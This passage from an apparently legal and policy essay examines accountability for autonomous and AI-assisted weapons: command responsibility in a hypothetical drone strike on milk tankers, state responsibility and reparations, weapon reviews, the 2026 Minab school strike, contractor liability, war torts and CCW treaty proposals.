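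Command responsibility applies without adaptation to crimes by the people who set up and operate the weapon. Suppose a crew loads a target profile that matches buses, or removes the boundary around a village to get more hits. If their commander hears about it and does nothing, she is in much the same position as an officer who ignores soldiers shooting prisoners. Reports of wrongful strikes matter for the same reason if they point to crimes by people rather than to faulty software.

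### Two strikes on a farm road

In a hypothetical case, a colonel commands a brigade whose drone crew releases loitering munitions over a farm road at dusk to hunt self-propelled guns. The weapon has passed reasonable tests. On Monday a munition hits a milk tanker and kills the driver and his son. The crew had followed its instructions, and neither the crew nor the colonel had any reason to expect the strike on the tanker. Nobody has committed a war crime, but the colonel has good reason to find out what went wrong.

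On Wednesday the brigade's technicians finish a fault report, which says that in low sun the munition's software can mistake the outlet pipe of a tanker seen from the front for a gun barrel. In their trials, the munition matched nine out of ten tankers to its target profile. An update will take two weeks, and until then the technicians recommend keeping the munition off that road at dusk. Two milk tankers use the road every evening. If the munition encounters both, the earlier formula gives a 99% chance that it attacks at least one.

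On Friday the crew flies at dusk again, and a munition hits another milk tanker and kills three people. The colonel's liability now depends on what happened to the report.

| Between the two strikes | The crew | The colonel |
|---|---|---|
| The technicians forgot to send the report | No crime | No crime, unless she had prevented an inquiry |
| She read it, kept it from the crew and ordered the Friday flight | No crime | Possibly guilty of a war crime as the person who ordered the attack |
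| It lay unopened on her desk, and the crew never saw it | No crime | Probably no war crime, but negligent |
| She banned dusk flights, and the crew secretly flew one | Possibly a war crime | Not liable unless she had reason to expect it, but must now punish or report the crew |
| The crew had read it, and she ignored a warning that they would fly anyway | Possibly a war crime | Possibly liable under command responsibility |

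The second row is morally the worst for the colonel, but command responsibility does not apply because her subordinates are innocent. A prosecutor would charge her for her own attack. He would face the difficulties already described for an operator who knows the error rate, though at 99% he could at least show that she was practically certain of killing civilians.

In the last row, the fault report alone would not put the commander on notice, because it shows that the weapon makes mistakes, not that her crew is about to commit a crime. She would have notice if, for example, a sergeant told her that the crew had read the report and was calling the tankers fair game. Banning dusk flights on one road for two weeks would then be an obvious measure, and Bemba would give her little help if she failed to order it. If she disciplines the crew on Saturday, she has met her duty to punish but not her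 earlier duty to prevent. The crew's guilt still depends on which mental standard the court applies, and if the crew is not guilty, the case against her also fails.

The unopened report is the most troubling case. The colonel plainly should have known about the fault, but the low standard of knowledge in Article 28 does not help the prosecutor, because it concerns knowledge of crimes by her forces and they committed none. The rule also creates a bad incentive, because she risks a war crimes trial if she reads the report and lets the crew fly, but probably only her career if she leaves it unopened.

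### Treating software as a subordinate

Some lawyers would close this gap by extending the doctrine. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that command responsibility theory will need to shift as armed forces adopt autonomous systems. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) offer the fullest version in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, where they want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train her troops would become a duty to ensure that the system is properly designed, tested and updated. The duty to intervene would require her to monitor the system and be able to override it. The duty to discipline would apply to the responsible humans. On this approach, the colonel who left the report unopened could be guilty, because she failed to supervise a subordinate she should have known was dangerous.

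Scharf and Bazzy write mainly about decision-support systems, with Lavender as their chief example. They may not need a new doctrine for such systems. If the disputed account of 20-second approvals is right, the analysts who approved the names were human subordinates. If their approvals were crimes, ordinary command responsibility could apply to officers who knew how the analysts worked and kept demanding more targets. The idea of a digital subordinate adds most, and is hardest to justify, where no human subordinate has committed a crime.

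They would also count developers, operators and procurement officers as commanders, arguing that these people shape the system's choices. This conflicts with the requirement of effective control. A programmer may have more influence over a strike than any officer, but if she has left the company by then, she cannot stop the weapon or punish its users. The Čelebići judges warned against convicting people for the acts of others where the link of control is absent or too remote.

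The wording of the Rome Statute is another obstacle. Article 22 forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Whether this rule applies to Article 28 is arguable, because Article 28 defines who is responsible for a crime rather than the crime itself. But a court that treated a software error as a subordinate's crime would be making new law to the defendant's disadvantage. States could amend the Statute instead.

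According to Scharf and Bazzy, Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake go further and propose strict liability. They rely on the ICTY's broadest form of joint criminal enterprise, under which a member of a criminal plan is liable for foreseeable crimes outside the plan. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this form requires foresight, that Cambodia's war crimes tribunal rejected it and that the International Criminal Court has never applied it. They would instead convict people as accessories of a "digital co-perpetrator", following the International Criminal Court's conviction of Germain Katanga for helping a militia that attacked a village. That comparison is weak because Katanga assisted a group of people who meant to commit crimes, and the rule used against him requires a common purpose, which a targeting program does not have.

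These proposals also conflict with the culpability principle, which allows a court to punish people only for their own fault and in proportion to it. Command responsibility already strains this principle by linking a careless superior to murder or torture, but in those cases a subordinate committed the crime and the superior had a duty to control him. The proposals require no guilty subordinate, so the colonel with the unopened envelope would become a war criminal even though nobody in the brigade meant to harm a civilian or knew that it would happen.

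A separate, lesser offence would be fairer. German law already punishes negligent failure to supervise subordinates who commit international crimes, with up to three years in prison. Legislators could create a similar offence for commanders who neglect safety reports about a weapon, without requiring that a subordinate commit a crime. It would describe what the colonel did wrong and remove her reason for leaving the envelope shut.

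### How much a commander has to understand

Any such offence raises the question of what an officer with no training in machine learning should have noticed. The fault report might have been forty pages of match scores that mentioned the milk tankers in an appendix. A court that expected her to find them would be holding her to an engineer's standard. Software can also change more often than commanders do, so a colonel may take over a weapon without anyone having explained its last three updates to her.

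A commander mainly needs to know what conditions the testers covered, what the weapon tends to confuse and whether anyone has reported a problem since. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* discusses a political declaration under which commanders should "exercise appropriate care", and takes this to mean decisions informed by the system's function, their training on it, and their knowledge of the target and surroundings. An army can make such decisions possible by giving her a one-page summary and an adviser with the authority to ground the weapon. If it gives her neither, much of the fault lies with the officers who put the weapon into service.

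Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, instead uses the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. Commanders would have to be able to do for a weapon roughly what the law expects them to do for troops, including investigating why it did something unexpected. This standard does not treat the weapon as a person, and it applies before the strike, when it can still save someone. An army that could not have found out why the first milk tanker was hit would not have met the standard and should not have flown again on Friday.

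### Military discipline

In *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), James Kraska of the US Naval War College argues that AI weapons create no accountability gap, because the commander is always directly and individually accountable for every means and method of warfare she employs. Kraska means military accountability, which is broader than criminal liability. A commander answers to her military and civilian superiors, who can remove her or end her career as well as send her to court.

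Navies apply command responsibility strictly, including when computer systems are involved. In August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain collided with a merchant ship near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew thought they had lost steering, but control had passed to another console of a touch-screen system they did not properly understand. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The navy also dismissed the admiral in charge of the fleet, who was not on board. Civilian investigators put much of the blame on the navy's poor oversight and training.

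Discipline can be strict without being unfair in the same way, because removing officers from command does not convict them of a war crime. It would apply to the colonel who left the report unopened, and it would not require proof of what the crew intended. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, also considers administrative accountability an overlooked answer to the problem.

Its weakness is that the armed forces decide whether to use it. The captain of the Vincennes, which killed 290 people when it shot down the Iranian airliner, faced no punishment and later received a medal for his time in command. The dead on the McCain were the navy's own sailors, whose families could press Congress for answers. A farmer whose son died in a milk tanker on the enemy's side of the front can't do that, and may never learn there was a fault report. Kraska is right that someone in the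 chain of command is always answerable to the army, but that doesn't mean anyone will answer to the farmer.

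## What states and manufacturers owe before and after an attack

Under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for breaches attributable to it and must repair the harm. The farmer whose son died in the milk tanker has a better claim against the enemy state than against anyone in its army, because he does not have to find out who mislaid the fault report. In theory, state responsibility is the strongest reply to the claim that nobody can be held responsible for what autonomous weapons do.

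### Responsibility without a guilty soldier

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. Courts treat most of its articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Soldiers are organs of the state, so what they do on duty counts as the state's conduct, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders.

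Article 91 of Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". A similar rule in a Hague Convention of 1907 has become customary law, so it binds the United States even though the country never ratified the Protocol.

The soldiers who tested the drone, loaded its target profile and launched it are all part of the state, so a court can judge their conduct together. Nobody has to decide whether the drone itself can act or choose.

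Attribution gets harder when a state gives autonomous weapons to fighters who are not its own. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that arming and financing the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. A government that supplies loitering munitions to a militia could rely on that ruling, unless its own officers directed the attacks.

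### When a malfunction is a breach

A claimant does not have to prove that any individual is guilty, but the state is not liable for every accident. The Commission left it to each rule to determine whether fault matters. The duty to take precautions is a duty of care, so a state that did everything feasible has not breached it, even if civilians died. Lawyers disagree about the rule of distinction. Some say a state breaches it whenever its weapon strikes civilians who were not near a lawful target. Most say a breach depends on what the attackers aimed at and reasonably believed, which would excuse an honest and careful mistake.

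A case from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia shows how a tribunal might treat a computer error. In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft sent to bomb the airport at Mekele hit a residential neighbourhood, including a school, and killed dozens of civilians. The claims commission that the two governments later set up did not find that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians, and it accepted that inexperienced crews might have loaded the wrong target data into the aircraft's computers. In 2004 it still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions.

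The same reasoning fits the invented case of the milk tankers. A court trying the colonel has to ask what she personally knew, but a tribunal hearing a claim against her state can ask what the whole army knew or could feasibly have found out.

| What went wrong | War crime by a person? | Breach by the state? |
|---|---|---|
| A crew loaded a target profile that matches buses, in order to kill civilians | Yes | Yes |
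| Technicians found the fault but forgot to send the report | No | Very likely |
| The report lay unopened on the colonel's desk | Probably not | Very likely |
| The army never tested the weapon in low sun | Probably not | Probably, if it could have |
| No reasonable test would have found the fault | No | Probably not |

State responsibility thus covers most of the cases that criminal law misses, but not the one in the last row, where the farmer has lost his son even though nobody has broken a rule.

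A state might also plead force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it impossible to comply with the law. The Commission's articles rule out this defence if the state helped to cause the situation or assumed the risk. A state that deploys a weapon knowing its behaviour is hard to predict has probably assumed that risk.

### Reviewing a weapon that can change

A state's duties begin long before an attack. Article 36 of Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Because the duty also covers acquisition, a country that imports a drone cannot rely on the exporter's review.

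Surveys have found only perhaps twenty or thirty states that conduct such reviews, out of 175 parties to the Protocol. The United States is not a party but has reviewed its weapons since 1974. Some governments may review theirs without saying so, because Article 36 does not require them to publish the results or even confirm that a review took place.

Lawyers can review a rifle design once because every copy behaves the same way, but for an autonomous weapon they have to judge how its software will respond to new situations. Testing can limit the uncertainty but requires many trials. If a weapon wrongly attacks a proportion *p* of civilian vehicles, the chance that it passes *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% shows that after *n* trials without an error, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For 300 trials, that is 1%. To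 show that the stricter profile in the earlier road example matched only 0.1% of civilian vehicles, the army would need about 3,000 trials without an error, all in conditions resembling the road where it meant to use the weapon.

If engineers retrain the software on new pictures of enemy vehicles after the trials, the results apply only to the earlier version of the weapon. The American directive on autonomy in weapons requires retesting after changes, which is sensible but slow. Ukrainian and Russian drone makers change their software within weeks to keep up with each other, and neither army is likely to wait for 3,000 trials. If a weapon keeps learning after launch, no review can cover the version that carries out the strike.

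Reviewers can make their task manageable by approving a weapon only for stated conditions. This fits the ICRC's view that users can assess an attack in advance only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small. A reviewer might clear a munition for use against tracked vehicles, in daylight, in areas without civilians, and require a new review for anything else. Crews then have to learn these conditions, partly through training. Protocol I requires states to teach their forces the law and to make legal advisers available to commanders. The crews in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 had learned to trust the system but not to recognise its false alarms, so training for an autonomous weapon should spend much of its time on how the weapon fails.

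### What an investigator needs

Under customary law, states must investigate war crimes that their forces may have committed and prosecute suspects where appropriate. Serious civilian harm should normally lead to at least a preliminary inquiry, because an army can't know whether a strike was a crime, a lesser breach or an accident until someone investigates.

The American inquiry into the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how records can help investigators correct mistaken testimony. The computers of the USS Vincennes had recorded their data on tape, so investigators could establish that the crew was wrong to say the aircraft was descending. The tapes also showed that the airliner was in its assigned air corridor and sending a civilian identification signal. Without them, the investigators would have had to rely mainly on the memories of a frightened crew.

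For an autonomous weapon, they would need at least the following:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact software version, target profile and match threshold | Whether the crew launched the weapon that reviewers had approved |
| Sensor data and match score for each strike | What the weapon reacted to |
| The area, duration and no-strike zones, and who set them | Whether the commander limited the attack properly |
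| The intelligence and warnings available to users, with dates | What they knew or could have found out |
| Test results and reports of earlier mistaken strikes | Whether the fault was foreseeable |

Of the five records, only the sensor data has to come from the weapon in flight. The other four can be kept at a headquarters, where the strike cannot destroy them. If an army says the evidence was destroyed with the drone, that explains only the loss of the sensor data.

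Investigators also need to know why the software mistook a bus for a tank. Engineers can produce a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network, but these maps can be misleading. A more reliable method is to run the recorded images through the same version of the software, changing one thing at a time, such as the angle of the sun or the shape of a pipe, until the software no longer identifies the bus as a tank. Investigators can do this only if somebody has kept that version.

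The attacking state could guard against tampering by depositing a digital fingerprint of each log with an outside body on the day of the strike. The fingerprint would make later changes to the log detectable without revealing any secrets.

Present practice falls well short of this, even for software that only assists people. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an American military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular air strikes. If that is true, the military cannot compare strikes made with AI to those made without it, and so cannot test the claim that AI spares civilians.

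### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, near a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

The missile was a Tomahawk, which is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because people chose its target. The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by the American company Palantir, helped them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible without it. The attack is a good test of how well a state can investigate a strike. A rich military has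 human analysts and computer records, and there are surviving witnesses, so this attack should be much easier to explain than one by a drone that lost its communications link.

Early accounts blamed human error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably a common human one and unlikely to have been caused by new technology. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school. Reviewers who did not compare these images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

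Later reporting described a larger role for the computer systems. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the systems did not exchange data. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the review found that outdated intelligence, cuts to staff working on civilian harm and reliance on Maven contributed to the strike. A French summary of Bloomberg's report, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, adds that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

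Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also reports that the Pentagon investigation found that AI-assisted targeting had contributed to the strike. The software may not have failed, since a program that correctly displays an out-of-date entry may still encourage a busy officer to treat it as current. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials similarly say that the systems largely worked as programmed and that their users may have been unable to keep up.

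The accounts therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest. All are consistent with an old file, a missed correction and nobody checking again before the strike. They differ on whether Maven made skipping that check more likely. To settle that, an investigator would need to know what the screen showed, including whether it gave the date of the imagery, and how long anyone looked at it.

Knowing whether an analyst, a database or a hurried officer failed matters a great deal for preventing another Minab, but it hardly affects the responsibility of the United States, because each was part of the American military's process for verifying targets. If the military could feasibly have compared two satellite images of a fixed building before the war's first strike, its failure to do so very probably breached the duty to take precautions.

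The only published official findings come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, whose members are independent experts. In September 2026 it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, as the Associated Press reports in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity. Its findings are not binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected them.

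Rona (2026) says in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission blamed a "reckless failure of target verification" but could have made a more convincing case for war crimes. That case is difficult to make if the attackers aimed at one particular building and sincerely thought it was part of a base, because they then neither meant to attack civilians nor fired without a specific target. Recklessness might be enough under the *Galić* reading, but a prosecutor would have to show that somebody was aware of the risk. A claim that the state failed to take precautions would not need that evidence.

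The United States had still not published its own findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Shalev reports that the head of US Central Command acknowledged in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, and that the UN investigators wrote to Washington three times without getting a reply. Members of Congress demanded the results in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Crust News, a partisan outlet, cites Bloomberg in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and says advisers to the defence secretary told staff to hold the report until after the elections on 3 November.

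In 1988 the Navy published most of its report on Iran Air 655 within seven weeks, though the US government did not acknowledge until the early 1990s that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired. After Minab, the American public had waited nearly nine months for a report. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would apply whether or not AI was involved.

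### Why families are rarely paid

A state responsible for a breach owes full reparation. It has to restore the earlier situation where possible, pay for damage it cannot undo, and acknowledge the breach or apologise where money is not enough. It must also stop any continuing breach and, where circumstances require, give assurances that the breach won't happen again. For an autonomous weapon, that could mean withdrawing a faulty target profile.

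International law mostly gives these claims to the victim's state, which may trade them away or never make them. Families usually can't sue. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing Italian courts to hear claims over Nazi war crimes, and that the gravity of the crimes did not remove that immunity. The Court hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and the International Criminal Court tries individuals. Families can sometimes sue in the attacking state's courts, but secrecy is often another obstacle there.

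A Dutch case shows how much the outcome can depend on which side has to explain the attack. In 2022 a court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled farm compound in the Afghan district of Chora in 2007. The government had not adequately explained why it had considered the compound a military target at the time. If more courts required armies to explain their attacks, an army that lost its logs would weaken its own defence rather than the family's claim.

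Iran Air 655 is close to the best case for victims. The United States never disputed who had fired, investigators had the ship's computer data on tape, and Iran was able to bring a case before the International Court of Justice in 1989 under aviation treaties. The United States contested the Court's jurisdiction and said the ship had acted in self-defence. The two governments settled in 1996, before any ruling. Without admitting liability, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians among the 290 dead, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others.

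The families received money after almost eight years, but no court decided whether shooting down the airliner was unlawful. Most victims of air strikes have no aviation treaty to invoke. After the attack on the hospital at Kunduz, the American military made condolence payments of about $6,000 for each person killed, also without accepting legal liability.

Unlike most victims' families, the families of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 can file a claim with a register of damage, which the Council of Europe set up for Ukraine in 2023. Russia has not agreed to pay any claims. The Minab families have no such register. The UN mission called for reparations but cannot order them.

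### Developers and manufacturers

If the state will not pay, a victim's lawyer may turn to the manufacturer. A criminal case would require proof that someone at the company helped with a crime and had the necessary state of mind. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death for supplying poison gas to Auschwitz, knowing that the SS used it to murder people. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals for making mustard gas.

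Most developers of autonomous weapons, by contrast, know only that an army will use their product to kill, which is lawful in war, and that it will sometimes hit the wrong person. The International Criminal Court, which cannot try companies, requires an accomplice to have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who programs a weapon to attack ambulances at a customer's request would meet that test. A firm that keeps sending updates after learning that its customer deliberately attacks civilians might be guilty in a national court that requires only knowledge. On the published facts, Nvidia, whose general-purpose minicomputers were found in Russian drones, falls far short of both standards.

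Under product liability law in many countries, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not negligent. But Human Rights Watch notes legal obstacles to holding developers liable in civil law, and these are formidable in the United States, home to many of the largest defence companies.

The main precedent there is *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the Supreme Court decided five to four in June 1988. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known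 to the contractor but not to the government. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government, and juries would second-guess military choices.

Machine learning fits these conditions poorly. If the army asked for a drone that recognises 95% of tanks and the company chose the training pictures, the government probably did not approve a precise design for what the software learned. The condition about warnings covers only dangers the company knew about, so a company that tests less has less to disclose.

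The defence would be much stronger against a claim about a missing safety feature. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". For example, Boyle could protect the supplier of a targeting program that doesn't warn users when an image is old, if the government had approved a detailed specification without such a warning.

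Foreign victims face another barrier in American courts. Families of the Iran Air passengers sued the United States and the companies that had built the Vincennes's Aegis combat system, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992. The court reasoned that the military in combat owes no duty of care to the people it directs force against, even by mistake, and that allowing suits against the manufacturers would indirectly create such a duty. American courts have since disagreed about how far the protection of contractors extends.

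A more promising way to make companies pay would be for a government to compensate the victims first, then recover the money from the supplier under a contract that requires accurate test reports and working logs. Unlike a family in Minab, the government would have access to the code and could refuse to buy the next version.

### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed a remedy for victims of autonomous weapons in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016). A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer must pay compensation. Under her proposal, a state would be liable for serious violations of IHL caused by its autonomous weapons, even if nobody had acted intentionally or carelessly. Individuals would still be separately responsible for war crimes. In a second article, *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including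 in lawful attacks.

The wider version would help the farmer even in the case in the table's last row, where no reasonable test would have found the fault. He would have to show that a particular state's weapon killed his son, but not what the colonel knew or how the software worked. A state that had to pay for every mistaken strike would also have a reason to test its weapons better and to use them in places with fewer people.

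Space law provides a precedent in a 1972 treaty that requires a state to pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million without accepting liability under the treaty. The outcome resembled the Iran Air settlement even though strict liability was in force.

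Military powers are also much less likely to accept such a rule for war than for satellites. Satellites rarely hit anyone, but a state fighting a long war could face thousands of claims, many from enemy territory where it cannot check the facts. An enemy might exaggerate casualties or place its forces among civilians to increase the compensation it could claim.

The amounts might not change behaviour much either. At the rates paid for Iran Air 655, and counting every adult as a wage earner, compensation for the 157 deaths at Minab would be about $29 million, or nearly $60 million after adjusting for inflation, roughly the price of twenty or thirty Tomahawk missiles. The money would mean a lot to the families, but a government at war could treat it as an ordinary expense.

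Another objection is that regular payments would let rich states pay to kill unlawfully. The objection has some merit, but a state could still be required to investigate and prosecute as well as pay, and at present states often do none of these. The 2016 version has a more serious flaw because an army could avoid liability by using artillery instead of autonomous weapons. A crime of recklessness limited to autonomous weapons would have the same flaw. The 2022 version removes the incentive to switch weapons, but it asks states to pay for nearly all the civilian harm they do in war.

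## Whether existing law is enough or a new treaty is needed

A crime of recklessness, an offence of neglecting safety reports and a scheme of war torts would all require new law. Governments in Geneva disagree about the more basic question of whether autonomous weapons need any binding rules of their own. Russia, the United States and some others think existing law is enough, while a majority of the CCW's members want to negotiate a treaty.

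### The argument that existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty differ in emphasis, but their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The existing rules on attacks apply to every weapon, whatever technology it uses.
2. Those rules bind people and states, who remain responsible when a machine selects the target.
3. So anyone who uses an autonomous weapon unlawfully can already be held to account.
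4. A ban drafted now, before anyone knows what these weapons can do, might rule out some that would spare civilians.
5. New binding rules would therefore add little and could do harm.

At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for "any preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions", according to the United Nations record. India wanted the experts to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technologies. Türkiye said the experts' work should not become the basis for a treaty.

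IHL is only partly neutral about technology, as the United States pointed out. In the December 2025 draft, IHL applied "regardless of the technology used". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the talks on 2 September, the American delegation objected that some rules cover only mines and others only incendiary weapons. It said that only the rules on attacks apply whatever the technology. The chair then removed the phrase.

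The American correction is accurate, but it weakens the case against a treaty. IHL has long combined general rules with specific rules for particular weapons. In 1995, the CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons even though the rule against unnecessary suffering already applied to lasers.

The claim about responsibility is sound for states, which are responsible for their armed forces whichever weapon they use. It is weaker for individuals. Türkiye, which opposed a treaty, told the experts that individual criminal responsibility is well established in general, but that its application to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention is "an evolving and not fully settled area of law". A government can reasonably hold that view and still prefer to leave the matter to courts and state practice, but this is different from saying that existing law is enough.

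The concern that a treaty would ban useful weapons applies more to some proposals than to others. None of the main proposals would ban a warship's missile defences or a munition that recognises tanks. A ban on weapons that target people would restrict armies more. A mistake would also be hard to correct in a body that decides by consensus, because any member could block an amendment.

Singapore, which shares the hope for binding rules, made a more practical objection. It told the preparatory meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines provides evidence on both sides. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the trade in such mines shrank to very little. In 2025, however, five European members that border Russia gave notice of withdrawal because they wanted mines for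 their defence.

### What a treaty could add

Supporters of a new treaty accept that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they argue that its general rules leave too much open, so each army can interpret them in its own favour. Austria warned the preparatory meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

Governments still disagree about how to apply the proportionality rule, including what counts as one attack and how sure a weapon's user must be of its target. Two armies could therefore send the same munition over the same road for the same three hours, and each could consider its conduct lawful under a different reading of the rules.

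Specific limits would also make breaches easier to prove. If a munition destroys a bread van and kills the driver, an investigator applying the existing rules has to reconstruct what the commander knew and expected. A treaty could give the investigator simpler questions to answer.

| Rule | What an investigator has to establish |
|---|---|
| Proportionality, as it stands | What civilian harm and military advantage the commander expected, and whether the harm was excessive |
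| Precautions, as they stand | What else the commander could feasibly have checked or done |
| A ban on target profiles that represent people | What the profile matched |
| A limit to military objectives by nature | Whether the profile also covered ordinary vehicles or buildings |
| A fixed limit on how long the weapon may search | When the crew launched it and when it struck |

The last three questions have fairly definite answers, and none requires the investigator to work out what the commander was thinking. But most of the answers are in the attacking army's files or in the wreckage. Without a duty to keep records and show them to someone outside the army, clear limits would help mainly when the attacker investigated itself honestly or, as in Zaporizhzhia, left a drone's code unencrypted.

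Clear limits also have drawbacks. A rule that allowed autonomous attacks only on military objectives by nature would forbid one on a civilian lorry full of shells, even on an empty road where the attack would be lawful today. A commander who kept within every limit might also claim to have done enough, although the general duties would still apply to her. A good treaty would have to specify that its limits are a minimum.

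Such a treaty would not cover decision-support systems. SIPRI (2025) cautioned that states may be missing a chance to link the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI.

### Two tiers, and the ban on targeting people

Most supporters of a new treaty want it to have two tiers. One would ban some autonomous weapons, and the other would regulate the rest by limiting their targets, area and duration of use and requiring human control. France, Spain and the United States have used similar language about prohibitions and regulation, which makes the two sides of the treaty debate sound closer than they are.

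They disagree about what belongs in the upper tier. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It also prohibited using them to attack civilians. Nearly all of this is already unlawful, so an army that thinks its weapons comply with IHL would not have to give up anything. The United States still objected to the clause on effects, which it regarded as a new prohibition on conduct that existing ones already cover.

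The ICRC wants the upper tier to ban some weapons that may be lawful now. In August 2026 it asked the experts to prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The ICRC's proposed ban also covers any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons", such as a drone that recognises soldiers on camera.

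This ban would cover the quadcopters in the reported Bakhmut test. It would not cover a Harpy, because the Harpy's target profile describes a radar, even though the strike may kill the radar's crew. It also would not cover the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, which was reportedly looking for objects, but the ICRC's separate limit to military objectives by nature would have ruled out that drone.

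Drafters would still have to settle cases such as motorcycles, which soldiers in Ukraine often ride to the front. A profile for a moving motorcycle necessarily includes its rider. Under the ICRC's wording, a state could argue that the profile represents a vehicle, even though almost every strike would kill a person in the open. The limit to objects that are military by nature would probably exclude ordinary motorcycles, which is one reason the two proposals work better together.

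Besides the danger to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers, the ICRC gives two reasons that concern events away from the battlefield. Police forces might adopt anti-personnel weapons made for war, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them. The worry about police would justify a ban on police use, but it does not by itself show that armies should give up the weapons. The worry about criminals is real, but a treaty would do less to stop them if all they need is a commercial drone and copied software.

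Stop Killer Robots adds an argument about bias. Software trained mostly on pictures of able-bodied men may be more likely to mistake a crutch for a rifle. Better data and testing could reduce such errors, but testers would first have to anticipate them.

The best objection to the ban is military. Because of jamming, weapons that need no operator are most attractive at the front, where much of the enemy is infantry. An army losing soldiers there will be reluctant to give up a drone that can find enemy infantry on its own, especially if no civilians are left in the area. Wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be in danger, but if software could reliably spare them, the legal case for the ban would be weaker and its supporters would have to rely more on ethical arguments.

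No version of the experts' text contained this ban. Bonnie Docherty called for one in Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), but was willing to leave it to treaty negotiations.

### Dignity and the Martens Clause

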